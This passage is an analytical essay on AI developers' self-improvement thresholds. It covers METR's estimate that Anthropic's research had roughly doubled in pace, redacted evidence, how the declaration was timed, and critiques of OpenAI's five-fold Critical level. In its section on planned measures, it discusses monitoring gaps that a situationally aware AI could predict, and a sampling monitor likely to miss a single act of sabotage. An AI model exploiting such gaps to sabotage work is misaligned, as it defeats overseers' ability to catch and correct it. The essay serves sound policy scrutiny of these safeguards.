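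Suppose, for example, that a company's models improve by 15 points a year for two years, from 100 to 130, and three months later a new model reaches 145. If the break is at the end of the second year, the company gained 15 points in a quarter of a year, or 60 points a year, and the multiplier is 4. If the break is a year earlier, it gained 30 points in 15 months, or 24 a year, and the multiplier is 1.6. The same models therefore put the company over a threshold of 2 with the later break date but not with the earlier one.

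An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing the break date for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as the month when most researchers began using coding agents. Otherwise, the fairest approach is to publish results for every reasonable date, as Anthropic did for two dates.

### April: faster progress, but not because of AI

One of the April multipliers was just below 2 and the other was far above it. Anthropic had clarified five days earlier that its threshold concerned the rate of overall progress, so the size of the acceleration could not rule out a crossing. The decision depended on the cause. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI was not responsible:

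- It could confidently trace the gains to advances made by human researchers.
- The index looks backwards, so it reflected the help that earlier models had given, not what Mythos Preview could do.
- A roughly four-fold gain in staff productivity does not produce a four-fold gain in progress.
- Early claims that AI had made large research advances did not hold up when the company investigated them.

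The first and last reasons are the strongest, because they rest on tracing particular improvements to the people or systems that made them, but outsiders could not check that work. The third reason is correct, but it shows only that the speed-up was less than four-fold, while the threshold was two-fold.

The second reason also points to a weakness in the index, which is that it detects acceleration late. If Mythos Preview sped up research, the effect would appear only after Anthropic had built and tested later models. By the time the index showed a doubling caused by AI, the models responsible would have been in use for months.

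### August: two versions of one report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the current wording of the threshold took effect. Anthropic had not released two of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company planned to keep the more capable of the two, Model 2, for internal use, but was not slowing development more broadly. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

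On automated research, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR later read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a multiplier of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

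The public statement was defensible as a best guess, since Anthropic thought its own estimate was probably too high. But it was misleading, because someone who read only that statement would have thought the company was well below the threshold. A multiplier of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, and no method available to Anthropic could measure so small a gap.

Anthropic also had to consider the other half of its threshold, whether models could replace all of its research staff. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an internal test called CoBench, in which a model tries to find the root cause of problems Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic considers a score of 85% to mean that a model could fully substitute for its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

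Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the capability index, which is about five weeks of progress at the earlier pace of about 15.5 points a year. But on CoBench it scored 12.5 percentage points higher, more than a third of the distance from Mythos 5's score to 85%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic focused on making Model 2 good at internal work and gave it fewer general skills. If so, a general index could understate progress in the ability that matters most for automated research.

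Anthropic described a doubling as a "potential early warning" of AI research that feeds on itself until effective compute grows between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold in a year. This is a good reason not to treat a multiplier of 2 as an emergency, but also a reason to announce a possible crossing early, because a warning loses its value if the company waits until it is sure.

### A review that depends on the answer

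When Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, its policy requires an outside review of the risk report covering that model if the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the report's conclusions.

The first condition creates a problem when it is unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. If Anthropic decides that it has not, the policy does not require anyone outside the company to check the hidden evidence behind that decision, even though such a review would be the most likely to catch a mistake.

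Anthropic's policy contains a partial remedy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. At least 200 employees must also receive each report unredacted and can raise concerns internally. METR was able to examine the August decision because Anthropic had separately agreed to a much deeper investigation.

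### METR's investigation

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed employees and examined records of how Anthropic used AI. They also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for analysing data.

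METR needed a way to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Brinsa reports that one of the most useful dates for this was the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

METR's multiplier of 1.9 was one of several results:

| Analysis | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
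| Using other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The third row is the most important for a threshold decision. At a multiplier of 1.1, a year brings about 13 months of normal progress, which would hardly be worth reporting, while at 2.9 it brings almost three years. Brinsa explains that the range comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. These assumptions determine how far apart two models are on the scale, so changing them can increase or reduce the newest models' lead even though the benchmark scores stay the same.

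METR's main estimate is also almost the same as the lower multiplier from April, though the two are only roughly comparable because the break dates and models differ. The size of the acceleration had not clearly changed in seven months, but more models now supported it, and METR now thought AI was the main cause.

METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applied to October 2026. For late 2025, METR judged that other causes had probably played a large part. In interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

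AI was still mainly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

In its companion review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

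### Objections to the estimate

The index covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that testers can grade, but Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. If half of those capabilities were improving 1.9 times as fast as before and the other half, such as choosing which research question to pursue, were improving at the old pace, the simple average would be 1.45, well below the threshold. METR acknowledges that the index's link to broader ability is uncertain.

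However, much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, such as writing and debugging the code for an experiment. Faster progress on those tasks could speed up research even if models' judgement improved slowly. But this argument is about the future, so it better supports a finding that Anthropic expects a doubling than a finding that it has observed one.

The small number of recent models is another weakness. In August, according to Mowshowitz, the company's Opus models were still on the old trend and only the Mythos models were ahead of it, by several months. Their lead could have been a single jump. The newer internal models in METR's data made a lasting change more likely, which weakens this objection considerably. But Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may still have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

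In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress that does not involve AI doing research. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

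This fits the lower multiplier that METR found when it included every developer, since OpenAI's earlier speed-up would already be part of the baseline. It also explains why the faster pace has lasted, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. If it is the whole explanation, there is little reason to expect Anthropic's progress to keep accelerating, and the company's threshold is crossed only if the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

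METR replies that the causes changed over time and that AI became the dominant one only in 2026. The public cannot weigh that reply properly because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Future data could help settle the question. A second speed-up at either company would be hard to attribute to reasoning training, since both had already adopted it. A steady pace at Anthropic through 2027 would support nostalgebraist's view.

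### The hidden evidence

METR could not publish most of its best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes him as agreeing that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

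His defence is partly persuasive. If the hidden evidence described methods for making models improve faster, publishing it could worsen the risk the threshold is meant to flag. But a regulator could examine it in confidence, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena it.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers are therefore relying on METR's judgement as well as on facts they cannot see.

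There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked the person's work. But METR depends on companies' goodwill for access, and Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

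### November: from "may imminently meet" to met

In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two documents on 5 November. The next day, Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

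The difference from Cotra's reading is smaller than it looks, because nobody can reliably distinguish METR's 1.9 from 2, and Anthropic's policy treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one. The choice of reading may matter more for Anthropic's duties, because the strictest ones apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company expects the doubling to come from future models, it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable.

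### What crossing required

The threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. Instead, the policy lists work that the company plans to have done by that point:

| Planned measure | What Anthropic had disclosed |
|---|---|
| Complete ambitious research projects on security | It had launched them by April, and then set more detailed goals |
| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs | In July, its monitors covered much of the work done by AI agents, but not all of it |
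| Assess models systematically for misalignment | It reported such assessments in August |
| Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than outside bounty hunters are | It listed this as a goal |
| Publish a risk report on all of this, with an outside review | METR had reviewed the August section on automated research |

The monitoring gap is the most serious of these. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as acknowledging in August that its monitoring missed some activity in ways that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict. One monitor examined a 25% sample of the potentially consequential actions it was meant to cover. Sampling can reveal a common problem, but that monitor would have a 75% chance of missing a single act of sabotage. Other safeguards might still catch it.

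METR's review also fell short of what the policy requires for a highly capable model. Outside reviewers must together cover every section of a risk report, and Anthropic must ask them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared almost 12 weeks after Axios reported on the August document. This timetable did not breach the policy, because Anthropic had not yet declared that the threshold had been crossed. But if research is moving at twice its former pace, 12 weeks brings as much progress as almost six months did before.

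Anthropic has committed to delaying development if necessary in two situations. In the first, it has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk before it goes ahead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic must match their standard. Anthropic needs detailed knowledge of what other companies are building to judge whether it is in either situation. It can also pause voluntarily, and Anthropic says in its policy that it would strongly consider doing so if that would make its models safer.

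The declaration therefore added few firm duties. Anthropic had already begun most of the planned work, published risk reports and given METR access. Its next regular report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. That report should show whether Anthropic treats any current model as highly capable, and so whether it accepts the full outside review this would require.

### Whether Anthropic saw the crossing in time

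Because expectations count, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it first expects the pace to double, even if it has not yet observed a doubling. Its statement suggests that it acted before the crossing, since it had not yet observed one. But a declaration based on expectations is early only if the company makes it as soon as it forms those expectations.

The answer therefore depends on which event counts:

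| Event | When it probably happened | The declaration on 10 November was |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic first expected a doubling | Possibly by mid-July | Up to 17 weeks late |
| The pace of progress doubled | Around October, if it has | Roughly on time, or early |
| AI research began to feed on itself explosively | Not yet | Early |

The first row follows the policy's wording most closely. By the August report, Anthropic had a central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Its models were still getting better at research. A company in that position would normally expect to reach 2 within months. Anthropic could reply that it thought its estimate was too high, and that one leading indicator was not enough for a forecast. Those points make the July date uncertain, but they do not explain why the public version left out the possibility of a crossing.

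If the July date is right, 118 days passed before the declaration. At double speed, that is enough time for almost eight months of progress at the old pace. The delay probably did little harm this time, because METR judged the risk from the July models to be low and crossing the threshold required little immediate action. The same delay would matter much more for a threshold that required a halt.

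Anthropic could have avoided most of the uncertainty by publishing probabilities in August. It could have reported, to use invented figures, a 40% chance that progress had already doubled and a 70% chance that it would double within six months. It could also have stated in advance which probability would count as expecting a doubling. Publishing real figures would have revealed nothing about how the company trains its models.

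## Testing whether a threshold is arbitrary or unfalsifiable

METR's multiplier of 1.9 for Anthropic was too close to the threshold of 2 to tell the two apart, and nobody has shown that 2 is much more dangerous than 1.9. These are separate problems. A threshold is arbitrary if its number, or the human role it names, isn't based on any harm, and unfalsifiable if no stated observation would settle whether a model has crossed it.

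A threshold can be arbitrary without being unfalsifiable, and vice versa. The proposal to halt development at a two-month time horizon gives testers something to measure, although the number is only a rough choice. Google's stealth level refers directly to a harm, the loss of human control, but Google names no test result that would be enough to rule it out.

### Why five-fold?

Critics have attacked OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, and especially its test of five-fold progress, on both grounds. The case that the multiplier of 5 is arbitrary runs as follows:

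1. A capability threshold should mark the point where existing safeguards stop being enough.
2. OpenAI's framework contains no calculation showing that this happens at five times the 2024 pace and not at three or eight times.
3. Anthropic, which faces much the same danger, chose a multiplier of 2.
4. The number is therefore a choice, and OpenAI could change it without contradicting any evidence.

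The comparison with Anthropic comes from *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the May 2026 critique that also proposed the two-month halt. Its main objection is that 5 is too high.

OpenAI could answer the charge, because its framework explains what the level is for. OpenAI worries that new risks will appear faster than its oversight can identify and reduce them. If a company deals with one generation of models at a time, that concern leads to a formula:

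highest manageable multiplier = weeks between generations in 2024 ÷ weeks needed to test and safeguard one generation

OpenAI's example implies about 20 weeks between generations in 2024. A company that needs ten weeks to test a new generation and build safeguards for it will fall behind once the multiplier passes 2. A threshold of 5 suits only a company that can do both in four weeks.

OpenAI took 25 days just to confirm that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At five times the 2024 pace, the next generation would have been due three days later. This is evidence that a threshold of five times is too high, although one case isn't enough to set the number, and AI may speed up safety testing too.

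### What would count as a crossing?

In the philosophy of science, a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Here the claim is a developer's statement that its models are below the threshold. The argument against OpenAI's level is:

1. A threshold constrains a developer only if some realistic result would prove that statement wrong.
2. OpenAI's Critical level depends on three terms that the framework doesn't define: a "generational" improvement, "several months" and a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
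3. Except in extreme cases, OpenAI can choose a reading of these terms that puts its models below the level.
4. No realistic result would therefore prove OpenAI wrong.

The May critique makes a slightly weaker claim, that the threshold is "hardly falsifiable". Suppose OpenAI trains four improved models in 16 weeks. If each is a generational improvement, the pace is one every four weeks, which is OpenAI's example of the Critical level. If it takes two of them to equal the step from o1 to o3, the pace is one generational improvement every eight weeks, only 2.5 times the 2024 pace. Even in the first case, someone could argue that 16 weeks doesn't count as several months.

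Recent data from OpenAI raises the same difficulty. According to overfeed.news, the company reports a steep acceleration in its models' perplexity in 2026. Nobody can tell whether this brings OpenAI closer to its Critical level, because the framework doesn't connect perplexity to that level. OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and both o1 and o3 came out in that period. The step from o1 to o3 is the company's own example of a generational improvement, but it would barely show up on the measure that its chief scientist now recommends.

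Another objection in the critique is that even the best-measured trend is so uncertain that a five-fold acceleration might be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Epoch AI's estimate of how long it takes to double the efficiency of pre-training, the first stage of training, has a confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The objection is overstated, because an error that changes the 2024 figure and the current one by the same factor cancels out when one is divided by the other.

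METR's results for Anthropic are a better guide to the uncertainty. Different reasonable methods gave multipliers from 1.1 to 2.9, all below 5. If OpenAI's models were improving at a similar rate, it could safely say that they had not met the five-fold test. But if its best estimate were 5, proportionally similar errors would mean the true multiplier could be anywhere from 2.9 to 7.6. The threshold is therefore falsifiable only while a company is far from it.

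OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity shows that a threshold doesn't need perfect wording. The definition includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems without human help. Nobody has defined "many", but people can observe whether a model breaks into a system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. That version lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, although two targets are arguably not "many".

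### Who checks the answer

Vague terms do more damage when the company that interprets them benefits from a lenient reading. According to the May critique, the GPT-5.5 safety report named no outside evaluator for self-improvement, while the nonprofit SecureBio and a US government institute tested the model's biological skills, and the security company Irregular and two government institutes tested its hacking skills.

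OpenAI partly answered this in July, when METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. But the self-improvement section of the GPT-6 Astra report, published in September, again names no outside evaluator. OpenAI's framework provides for independent capability testing only if the company decides that a release warrants it.

The critique also objects to what it calls an escape hatch, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what has happened, announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but OpenAI itself decides whether the last one is met.

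It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to do to end a halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, notes that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company sets its own standard for resuming.

### Critics who want a different line, or none

The May critique argues that both halves of the Critical level come too late. By the time a model is a superhuman researcher, it can already do AI research better than the best people. The critique estimates that the five-fold test involves a delay of about three years' worth of progress, and its author expects progress to keep accelerating past five-fold.

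The critique argues both that nobody can tell when a model crosses the threshold and that the threshold comes three years too late. These claims are consistent because the second assumes that "several months" means six. If OpenAI accepts that reading, the threshold is late, and if it doesn't, nobody knows how late the threshold is.

Other critics doubt that any such threshold corresponds to the real danger. In the discussion below the critique, one participant argues for stopping now because each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a pause harder. They also suspect that existing AI could already cause a great deal of gradual disempowerment, and that this hasn't happened yet only because companies and social norms take time to adapt. If so, the harm could occur even if the multiplier stayed at 1.

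Better definitions would not satisfy these critics. Their argument is a reason to measure how much influence people are losing to AI, but it doesn't show that the pace of research is irrelevant, because faster research leaves less time to respond to any danger, including this loss of influence.

### Four replies and where they fail

Any threshold on a continuous quantity is partly a convention. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, for example, does not mark a sudden change in risk. Biological thresholds are also partly conventional. For one test of how well a model predicts the effects of changes to a protein, OpenAI set a preliminary pass mark of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says choosing the number was difficult.

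This reply works against anyone who demands a uniquely correct number, but it fails when the plausible range is very wide. Crash records show roughly where a speed limit should be, and convention settles the last few kilometres an hour. In AI research, thresholds of 2 and 5 can imply hugely different growth in effective compute, so choosing between them is more than a matter of convention.

A developer can also fix a vague threshold by naming a baseline, a period and a measure, which is the best answer to the charge that the threshold is unfalsifiable. But a precise measure may miss part of the danger, and a company can learn to improve its results on the measure without improving safety. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on the grounds that they allow flexibility while risk assessment is still immature. METR found that two other developers, xAI and Magic, rely much more on quantitative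 benchmarks.

A developer can treat a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule this out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold as a result. This shows that a developer will sometimes delay training even when it is unsure whether a threshold has been crossed.

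The approach fails when the doubt never goes away. With uncertainty as large as METR's, a company whose best estimate was only 1.3 could not rule out a true multiplier of 2. The precaution would in effect lower the threshold from 2 to 1.3, and a developer might then abandon the threshold. Anthropic dropped its entry-level research threshold two weeks after reporting that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. The developer also decides how much evidence is enough to rule out a crossing.

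The last reply is that outside assessors can reach a verdict even when a threshold is imperfectly worded, as METR did on Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. But METR had access to internal records and a number to test against. Without such a number, two honest assessors with the same records could still disagree about whether a model was a superhuman research scientist.

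Outside assessors are not always stricter than the company. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers and phones, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The deciding evidence came from OpenAI's own experts. An assessor that relied only on its own tests might have put Astra below the Critical level, so outside assessors also need to see a company's internal results. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers procedure, not whether the company's conclusions were right.

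### Six questions for any threshold

The following questions can reveal whether a threshold is unfalsifiable:

1. What is observed? A good answer names a measure that two teams could apply and get similar results.
2. Against which baseline? It gives dates or a comparison group.
3. Over what period? It states how long the change must last.
4. With what attribution? It states how strong the evidence must be that AI is the cause.
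5. Who decides? It names someone who doesn't profit from the answer.
6. What follows? It lists specific actions and who can end them.

The table applies the questions to three thresholds for AI research and one for manipulation. "Partly" means that the policy answers the question but can still be interpreted conveniently.

| Question | Anthropic, doubled progress | OpenAI, Critical (five-fold half) | Google, acceleration level 1 | Google, harmful manipulation level 1 |
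|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is observed? | Partly: overall AI capabilities, with no named measure, and a forecast is enough | Fail: generational improvements, with one example and no measure | Fail: AI progress, with no measure | Partly: changes in beliefs and behaviour, with no minimum size |
| Against which baseline? | Pass: progress without significant AI help, including the fastest over three model generations | Pass: 2024 | Fail: "historical rates", with no dates | Partly: a world without generative AI, which no longer exists |
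| Over what period? | Partly: a minimum for the baseline but not for the faster period | Partly: "several months" | Fail: none | Partly: during interactions with the model, but not how long the change must last |
| With what attribution? | Pass: AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part | Partly: the model must be the cause, with no standard of proof | Partly: AI must be the cause, with no standard of proof | Pass for beliefs, which an experiment can test, but not for severe harm |
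| Who decides? | Partly: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Partly: OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | Fail: internal governance bodies that the framework doesn't name | Fail: internal governance bodies that the framework doesn't name |
| What follows? | Pass: a list of planned measures | Partly: a halt until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | Partly: recommended security level 3, and a written safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Partly: recommended security level 2+, and a written safety case before release |

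Anthropic's threshold does best on these questions, but METR still needed 11 weeks to produce an estimate. The threshold passes the last question, but that doesn't make it strict, because Anthropic can carry out every measure on its list without slowing down.

Google's acceleration level does worst. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it can accept weaker security than it recommends if other developers protect similar models no better. Google could improve the level a great deal with little effort by giving the dates of the historical period and stating how large an acceleration counts as substantial.

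Google's manipulation level is easier to test than its exploratory label suggests, at least for beliefs. For example, Google could say that a model meets the level if it shifts opinion by at least 15 points in a randomised experiment and half the effect remains after three months. The requirement that severe harm could reasonably follow is harder to test, because it depends on how many people the model reaches.

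A threshold can pass all six questions and still be arbitrary. For example, a rule that safeguards apply once progress is 1% faster than in 2024 could be clear but have no connection to any harm. The number needs a justification, such as the time a company takes to test and safeguard a generation of models.

### Rewriting OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August, so it can repair the five-fold test. It first has to decide what to measure. Pachocki suggested perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for controlling the pace of AI but considers it much better than computing power alone, because more efficient use of computing power is a large part of the acceleration.

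Perplexity has two drawbacks as the main measure. It misses gains from reasoning, and outsiders could not check OpenAI's published figures. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that those figures come from a set of the company's internal source code. An outside body could fix the second problem by testing every developer's models on the same secret text. A capability index like Anthropic's would also register better reasoning, so it is the better choice despite its uncertainty.

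Suppose OpenAI's best models gained 15 points on such an index in 2024, and the company needs ten weeks to test and safeguard a generation, which gives a multiplier of 2. The rewritten threshold could read:

> OpenAI has reached the Critical level if its best score on the index, counting internal models, rises by at least 15 points in any six months, which is twice the 2024 pace. An outside assessor that OpenAI does not choose will check the scores every three months and publish its decision within 30 days. The assessor will treat AI as the cause unless OpenAI shows that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If the assessor finds that OpenAI has reached the Critical level, OpenAI will stop training more capable models until the assessor accepts that every safeguard on a list published in advance is working.

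OpenAI would have to publish the index, its method and the 2024 figure beforehand. A 12-point rise in six months would then be below the threshold, and a 16-point rise would be above it. The threshold would apply after a year's worth of normal progress, compared with two and a half years' worth under the current wording if "several months" means six.

The most obvious problem is false alarms. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 once it allowed for uncertainty in each model's score. If that is a 95% interval and OpenAI's scores are equally uncertain, a true multiplier of 1.8 would produce a reading of 2 or more about a quarter of the time. With four checks a year, OpenAI could expect about one unnecessary halt a year. A true multiplier of 2.2 would produce a reading below 2 about as often. Using six months of data would probably make both errors more common, because few new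 models would appear in that time. OpenAI could reduce false alarms by requiring two high readings in a row, but a real doubling would then continue for another three months before the halt.

The rewrite would also narrow the threshold, since an index may not capture better judgement or a new ability to run experiments without help. The assessor should therefore be free to declare a crossing on other evidence, but not to dismiss a crossing that the index shows. This brings back some subjective judgement, which can only make the assessment more cautious.

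A fixed measure gives OpenAI new ways to avoid being found to have crossed the threshold. It could stop tuning its models for the benchmarks in the index, or delay giving a finished model to the assessor. The assessor would therefore need to see training records and choose some of the tests itself. This is expensive, and a regulator or an industry fund would have to pay if the assessor is to be independent of OpenAI.

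OpenAI would have to give up some secrecy as well. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing perplexity figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, and quarterly scores for unreleased models would reveal more. The assessor could keep the exact scores confidential and publish only its decision, but the public would then have to trust the assessor.

The biggest drawback is that OpenAI might have to stop while its competitors continued. The current framework reduces that risk through a clause on other developers, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards. The rewrite could keep the clause but have the assessor decide whether OpenAI has met the clause's conditions. Even then, a halt at twice the 2024 pace would probably come sooner than one at five times that pace, so OpenAI would have to accept a greater chance of losing its position in exchange for a threshold others could enforce.
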